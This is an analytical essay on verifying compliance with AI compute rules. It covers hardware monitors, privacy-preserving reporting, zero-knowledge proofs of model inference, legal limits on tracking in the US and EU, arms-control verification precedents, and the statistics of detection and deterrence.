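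### Monitoring without remote control

Some objections in this dispute apply only to remote disabling, while others also apply to a monitor that can only report.

| Objection | Does it apply to a read-only monitor? |
|---|---|
| A foreign government could shut the chips down | No, though it could still block future sales |
| Hackers could take over the switch | There is no switch, but they could exploit the monitor or steal its records |
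| The owner can't tell what the function does | Only if its code is secret |
| Outsiders learn where the chips are | Yes, because this is the monitor's purpose |
| The owner hasn't freely consented | Yes, if the monitor is compulsory |
| The monitor could later become a switch | Yes, if someone else can change its software |

The last objection has some basis in American politics, since Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, also wants chips to require a licence to operate. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that location checks are a first step toward licensing. A designer could address that suspicion by putting the monitor in a component that cannot control the chip, whatever software the component runs.

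Control is also possible without outside monitoring. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) argues that the owner of such a device should be able to trust that it will never covertly leak or alter the owner's data, regardless of later updates. The authority should be able to block certain computations, but only under policies it has disclosed. Several parties would have to approve a policy change, and they could permanently give up the power to impose some kinds of restriction. The device could even check its own location without sending anything out, by using signed satellite signals received over a link that carries data only inwards.

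The less objectionable design depends on what the operator fears. A hospital would probably rather share its power readings than risk a shutdown during an emergency, but an AI company training a secret model might accept the risk of a shutdown to keep its readings private.

Foreign customers can also buy other chips. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next main model on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Export controls probably explain most of this, but compulsory monitoring gives buyers another reason to choose chips that no American recipient can monitor. The Action Fund expects the opposite among allies, because location checks could let the United States sell them more chips. That is plausible for countries that can't otherwise get enough chips, but less so for China.

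### Verdicts, totals and sealed records

Operators can reveal less by processing records locally and sending only a verdict, such as "this training run stayed below the limit". Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing can similarly alert the provider of a hosted model without showing it the conversation.

A verdict shows only what a particular program concluded, so the recipient needs attestation to know which program ran. The recipient also can't investigate a suspected false alarm without asking for more data. The operator should insist on fixed questions, because a recipient who could keep asking whether usage was above a new limit could halve the range of possible values each time. Twenty yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one number out of 1,048,576 (2²⁰).

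Aggregation reveals a total but not the figures behind it. Suppose a regulator wants to know the total computing used by three cloud companies, and each company wants to keep its own figure secret. Each company splits its figure into two random-looking numbers and sends them to separate servers. All sums drop the thousands, so a company could split 120 into 733 and 387, which add up to 1,120.

| Company | Secret figure | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
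|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 733 | 387 |
| B | 300 | 415 | 885 |
| C | 80 | 962 | 118 |
| Total | 500 | 110 | 390 |

The servers publish 110 and 390, which add up to the correct total of 500. Neither server can work out any company's figure unless the two share their data. The method requires almost no extra computing, but a company can still submit a false figure, and a total doesn't show who broke a rule. Totals can also reveal secrets when few people contribute to them. In 2018, a map of combined exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in places where hardly anyone else used the app.

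When a recipient needs the full records for an investigation, the operator can encrypt them and split the key among several parties. Suppose the key is 17. The line y = 17 + 5x passes through (1, 22), (2, 27) and (3, 32), and each of three parties gets one of these points. Any two parties can draw the line and find the key where x = 0, but a party with only one point can draw a line through it for any key. (Real systems use very large numbers and remainders.) Splitting the key stops any single party from browsing the records, but it slows urgent investigations and doesn't prove anything about the records themselves. The parties also have to be independent. The US government planned to split the Clipper chip's keys between two agencies, which did little to reassure people who distrusted the government as a whole.

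Some secrets also lose their value with time. A training schedule matters much less to competitors once the model is on sale. An operator could therefore send a hash of its records now and the records themselves six months later. It should hash a random number together with the records so that the recipient can't find the contents by guessing. When the records arrive, the recipient can use the hash to check that the operator hasn't changed them, but it can't act on them before then. The operator might also refuse to hand them over, much as Iran kept the IAEA's sealed recordings. Storing an encrypted copy elsewhere, with a split key, would prevent that.

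### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. One of the simplest, by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, lets a person prove that they know a secret number. In a toy version, every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. The secret is 7, and the public number is 13, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13.

1. The prover picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
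2. The checker replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The prover computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the prover subtracts 22 and sends 3.
4. The checker computes 2³ = 8 and 16 × 13³, which also leaves 8. They match, so the checker accepts.

A cheat who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. With realistically large numbers, the chance of guessing the right one is negligible. The exchange doesn't reveal the 7, because the random 4 hides it. Anyone could invent a convincing exchange without knowing the secret by choosing the challenge and reply first and working backwards.

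The same idea can apply to a language model's calculations. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then attaches a proof to each answer.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains that FlashProve hides the model's weights but not the conversation, because the checker needs both the prompt and the answer. This suits customers, who already have the conversation, but a regulator would have to see it or require a different proof that keeps it hidden. FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random choices. It doesn't hide the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak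 information about the weights.

### What proofs about large models cost

FlashProve uses roughly 72 to 94 times the GPU time needed to answer the same requests normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system that proves a whole answer exactly, including any random choices, but is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that it would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

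*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method, in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, then reveals a few of them and some weights. The paper compares this method with zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system.

| System | Model size | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
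| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 19 MB per request | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| Lightweight method | 7 billion | About 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds | No |

Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. It uses a whole-number version of the model, which agrees with the original on the most likely next token in 86% of cases. FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, according to Solberg, so the two systems' times aren't quite comparable.

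IFP called such methods egregiously expensive for AI when it proposed its hardware programme. That is still true for proving every answer, but not for spot checks. For an operator serving a million requests a day in the version FlashProve covers, proving a random 1,000 would add about 7–9% to its GPU time. The recipient could check all 1,000 proofs in under five hours on one machine. As with rerunning a sample, the recipient would have to choose the requests after the operator had committed to its answers.

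Training is much harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a test on 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. At that speed, covering a trillion tokens of training would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware, so these proofs too can only cover samples.

### Limits in US law

The Fourth Amendment protects people and businesses in the United States from unreasonable searches by the government. Two appeals courts have reached opposite results on compulsory tracking.

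In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2016), a court in Chicago upheld the rule requiring electronic recorders in trucks. It reasoned that even if the recorders amounted to a search, the government may inspect a "pervasively regulated" industry without a warrant if it has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary, and the rules limit what inspectors can do. Trucking had a long history of safety regulation, and drivers often falsified paper logs. The recorders noted a truck's position only at certain times and to within about a mile, or ten miles during personal use. Congress had also ordered the agency to write the rule. The same court had thrown out an earlier version in 2011 because the agency hadn't addressed the risk that employers would use the recorders to harass drivers.

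In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), the court in New Orleans struck down a rule that required owners of charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to install devices that reported the boats' positions to the government around the clock, even when the boats weren't fishing. The court found that the fishing statute didn't authorise this, and that the agency had failed to answer privacy objections or show benefits that justified the costs. It thought the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment but based its decision on these narrower grounds.

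A rule requiring data centres to report their chips' locations every hour would involve constant tracking, like the rule for boats, though chip locations reveal much less about a person's movements. The rule would have a better chance in court if Congress had clearly authorised it and the agency could explain why less frequent reports wouldn't be enough.

AI companies could also argue that theirs is not a pervasively regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Other businesses must normally have a chance to challenge a demand for their records before they face a penalty for refusing. A regulator could meet that requirement by making AI operators keep logs but letting them contest each request to see the logs.

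These protections give little help to the foreign cloud companies that NVIDIA now requires to report. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private companies acting on their own, and in 1990 the Supreme Court held that it doesn't cover searches of a non-resident foreigner's property abroad.

### Limits in EU law

The EU's GDPR covers information about identifiable people. Prompts often contain such information, and so do usage records linked to a named employee. Power readings from a GPU in a shared data centre usually don't, so the GDPR offers little protection if they reveal a company's product plans.

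Data minimisation, where it applies, means collecting only what a stated purpose requires. If the purpose is to check that chips are still in Malaysia, a recipient of timed replies has no good reason to collect customers' names too. Necessity means no less intrusive method would work as well, and proportionality means the benefit justifies the intrusion. Better privacy techniques can therefore change what is lawful. Once a local verdict is enough to enforce a rule, a regulator will find it harder to justify demanding transcripts.

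EU courts apply similar tests to legislation. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a law that made telecom companies keep records of nearly everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. The records didn't include what people said or wrote, but the court found that together they could reveal a great deal about people's private lives. It objected that the law covered people with no connection to serious crime, and that the authorities could see the records without prior approval from a court or independent body. A law that made AI companies keep usage records on all their users would face the same objections. One that covered only high-risk systems and required independent approval for access would be easier to defend.

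## When the reports deserve trust

Monitoring is worth the burden on operators only if the recipient can rely on the reports. Suppose a state reports that its data centres have trained no AI model above an agreed size. Six premises must be true before a rival can conclude that the state has kept its promise and will keep doing so.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The sensor measures the right thing | The reports may be accurate while the danger grows |
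| The sensor is genuine | The reports are not evidence of anything |
| The records arrive whole | The violation may be in the missing part |
| The reports cover all relevant hardware | The conclusion holds only for declared sites |
| Someone competent examines the reports | Evidence of a violation goes unnoticed |
| Violations have consequences | The recipient learns of violations but can't deter them |

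Baker and colleagues built a similar list of claims, designed to logically imply compliance if all are true. But a recipient will never be certain of every claim. If it is 90% confident in each of the six premises above, and they are independent, its confidence that all six are true is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. To be 90% confident in all six, it needs more than 98% confidence in each.

An operator could also split a violation across several places. If a treaty forbids undeclared work on more than 10,000 chips, a state might misuse 6,000 at a declared site and hide another 6,000 elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit, here 5,000 chips.

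Earlier methods, such as hash chains and outside counts, address missing records. They can't supply records that nobody made, as the IAEA found after Iran had the agency's cameras removed.

### Measuring the right thing

A monitor can count training operations perfectly and still miss the danger. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above a legal limit, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the limit. If the rule covers only models on the market, the limit will achieve little even though every report is accurate.

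Limits also become outdated. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after two years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁶ when the limit was set. Unless someone keeps lowering the limit, accurate reports will gradually stop being reassuring.

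### Trust in both directions

When the operator and the recipient are rivals, the recipient must be able to trust the data, and the operator must be able to trust that the device sends nothing else. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the arms-control terms for the two checks. Authentication is the recipient's check that the device works and that nobody has tampered with it, and certification is the operator's check that it is safe and leaks no secrets.

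Each side would like to be the last to handle the monitoring device. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days before a visit. The host could spend up to eight hours partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. Inspectors then tested little more than whether the detectors responded to a known radiation source. This arrangement was tolerable because the devices only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A monitor that has to recognise AI training would be much more complicated.

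Vavrek and colleagues tried a more thorough check, in which the inspector runs the device through a secret, random sequence of settings before handing it over, repeats the sequence after getting it back, and compares the results statistically. This tests the hardware, firmware and software together, whereas a hash of the source code covers only the code. The check detected both kinds of tampering they tried. The recipient of an AI power meter's readings could test the meter in much the same way with a series of known electrical loads, provided the operator could not undo any tampering before returning it.

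The two sides can also develop the equipment together, so that neither has to rely on a device whose full design only the other knows. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to check a limit on underground nuclear tests.

### Information barriers

An information barrier lets a device take a sensitive measurement but show only an agreed result. According to *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)*, the barrier must reveal only non-sensitive information and ensure that information accurately reflects the measurement. For example, a device might compare a warhead's radiation with that of a warhead already accepted as genuine, and display only "match" or "no match". A barrier for AI might analyse a chip's detailed power readings and report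 only "no training detected".

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that both sides then need assurance that the barrier itself has no hidden functions that could leak or falsify data. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, made this easier to establish by building a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. An H100 has about 19 million times as many. The 6502's designers never imagined such a use, so they had no reason to plant a backdoor for it.

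These devices have a discouraging history. Kütt and Glaser found that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted system, and *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. Politics was also to blame. *Verification Is Possible* describes the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a workable way to verify plutonium from weapons programmes without revealing its secret properties, but the project ended because the political mood changed in Washington and Moscow. It suggests that rivals can agree on a design, although they never had to rely on this one in a working treaty.

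One advantage of AI monitors is that their short answers can't carry much of a model. If 10,000 devices each send one yes-or-no answer a day, smuggling out a one-terabyte model through those answers would take about two million years. But one answer could still reveal something valuable, such as whether a large training run had begun. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators physically limit both the amount and the content of what the devices send. Keeping the devices off the internet would also make it harder for the recipient to sabotage many of them at once.

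### Choosing devices at random

Each side can take apart devices like the one it is about to use, though not that device itself. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a procedure in which the inspectors supply *n* copies of the instrument, the host may take apart *n* − 2 of them, and the last two are for the inspection. If there are ten copies and the host chooses eight at random, it has an 80% chance of opening a single copy in which the inspectors have hidden a transmitter. If they have hidden transmitters in three or more, the host is certain to open at least one of those.

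The recipient needs similar protection, because the operator might alter some copies while examining them. Suppose the operator alters *k* of ten copies, and the recipient then randomly picks one to install and another to take home and dismantle. The operator gets away with it only if the installed copy is altered and the dismantled one isn't, which has a probability of

(k / 10) × ((10 − k) / 9)

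The operator does best by altering five copies, which gives it a 28% chance of success. If the recipient dismantles two copies instead of one, the operator's best chance falls to 17.5%. If the operator had to succeed at five separate sites, with one copy dismantled for each, its chance would be about 0.2%.

The same idea works if the operator supplies the equipment. In a 2010 exercise described by the UK government (2012), the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment for security reasons, but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection.

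These procedures establish that a device is genuine at installation. A warhead inspection is short, but an AI monitor might stay on the operator's premises for years, so it also needs seals and repeated random inspections. These are especially important because attestation alone can't rule out tampering by an owner with physical access.

### Who holds the keys and approves updates

A software update can change what a trustworthy monitor does. The company that makes a chip normally approves its firmware, so anyone with the company's signing key could change every monitor of that type. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could transfer this authority from the company to the Verifier. This solves the recipient's problem, but the operator then has to worry about what the Verifier might install.

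Each update could instead require approval from both sides, and Dalrymple would let the approving parties change the approval rules too. One state or a small group could then start the scheme and admit others later without replacing the chips. Dalrymple also wants governments to be able to update policies perhaps every ten minutes, so that they can respond to an emergency. Nobody can properly review new code that quickly. Fast updates would be safer if they could only adjust settings within limits that everyone had already approved, while new code went through a slower process.

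Ansari classifies this kind of shared control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled how to choose the signatories. Another open question is what to do when a signatory doesn't respond. Treating silence as refusal means one state can block an urgent security repair, but treating it as consent means a state that loses its connection could receive an update it would have rejected.

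Besides signing updates, the chip's designer supplies the reference values for attestation. It could also understate a chip's speed so that the accounts omit some of the chip's work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create the reference values together and compare the chip's performance with that of chips they already know.

All this depends on a very concentrated chip industry. TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel are the only other major makers. Ansari points out that this concentration makes it practical to require monitors in new chips, but leaves importing countries dependent on a few states, mainly the United States. The IAEA, by comparison, operates with its members' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

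Ansari estimates that the concentration could also weaken enough to end this leverage sometime between about 2032 and 2036. Monitors built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so even if work had begun in April 2026, they would not be widespread until sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

### Hardware that nobody declared

Perfect reports from declared sites don't rule out undeclared ones. *The Closing Window* warns that smuggled chips may be missing from official records, and that states might stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect or refuse to let anyone track chips at military sites. Honest states also have the problem of convincing their rivals that they are hiding nothing.

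The share of chips covered can be misleading. If a state declares 980,000 GPUs and hides another 20,000, the reports cover 98% of its hardware. But the hidden GPUs can perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in a 60-day training run, as in the earlier example. That is four times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

Monitors can't find these chips, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Baker and colleagues list sales records, satellite images, information from data centre suppliers, and inspections for hidden rooms during construction. They also recommend interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, which need less preparation than new hardware and could also expose tampering with monitors.

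These methods work better when more people know the secret. If 100 people know about a hidden site and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. Baker and colleagues therefore expect these methods to become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people need to know.

### What an alarm means

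Suppose 1 site in 1,000 violates the rules, and a monitor catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites. Among 100,000 sites, the results would be as follows:

| | Flagged | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Complying | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. A clean report lowers the chance that a site is violating the rules from 0.1% to about 0.005% (5 ÷ 98,906). The monitor is therefore good at clearing sites, but its alarms are too often false to justify a penalty without a closer look.

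A second check with the same error rates would help considerably if its errors were independent of the first check's. Of the 1,094 flagged sites, it would flag about 90 violators and 10 innocent sites, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, requiring both checks to flag a site would catch only 90% of violators. If both checks relied on the same power readings, they might make the same mistakes, and the second would help much less.

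Repeating a check also produces more false alarms, as Vavrek and colleagues note. If each weekly check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant site, about 41% of compliant sites would be flagged at least once in a year.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how common violations are. If 1 site in 10 violates the rules, 91% of alarms from the original monitor are real. Two governments could therefore agree on the monitor's error rates but disagree about how likely an alarm is to be real, because they disagree about how common cheating is.

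These figures apply only to declared sites. If there is a 2% chance that a state has a secret data centre, clean reports from its declared sites barely change that chance. The 2% is then about 400 times the remaining risk at any one declared site.

### Examining the reports and acting on them

Someone has to investigate the 1,094 alarms. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of examiner. A fixed program can keep the recipient from learning much, but its designers have to foresee every way of cheating. Human auditors can follow up unexpected clues, but they remember the secrets they see. AI auditors might follow up clues and then have their memories erased, though both sides would first have to trust the AI and the machine running it.

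For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. The recipient could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive monitoring there, call for a temporary pause of the machines, or impose a partial penalty. This gradual approach suits a monitor whose first alarm is probably false.

The recipient may also have to work out who is responsible. If a company misuses rented chips, the fault could lie with the company, the cloud provider or a government that secretly approved it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations. If one of them stays silent about a violation it should have noticed, that suggests it was involved.

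### Is likely detection enough?

Ansari argues that monitoring hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. It only needs to make cheating cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance, and to ensure that tampering by states leaves evidence that someone can later find.

Deterrence can work even when some cheating would go undetected. Suppose a state would gain *G* from a forbidden training run, and other states have a probability *p* of detecting it in time to stop it and impose a loss *L*. Cheating doesn't pay if

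(1 − p) × G < p × L

With a 90% chance of detection, the penalty has to be only a little more than one-ninth of the gain.

*The Closing Window* gives reason to doubt that states would accept this. It argues that states will agree to prolonged restraint only if they are confident their rivals are also holding back. A government might consider a 10% chance of missing a rival's decisive advance too high, even if cheating would be a bad bet for the rival.

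Detection may also come too late. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run it, and nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A state caught after training could therefore keep its gain. It would then lose by cheating, on average, only if G < p × L. With the same 90% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 1.1 times the gain, or ten times as large as before. Hastings-Woodhouse wants verification that works in real time and ideally prevents violations. But prevention requires the power to stop another state's chips, which many states would refuse to accept.

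The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, as *The Closing Window* acknowledges. But each had so many warheads that hiding a few more would have made little difference, whereas one secret AI model might matter much more.

Requiring only that a violation will likely be detected is reasonable when the violation takes months and other states can interrupt it. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days and a monitor exposes it within a week, other states have at least 83 days to respond. The same standard is poor for a dangerous model that already exists, because someone could run it on a few undeclared GPUs and do serious harm before anyone noticed.
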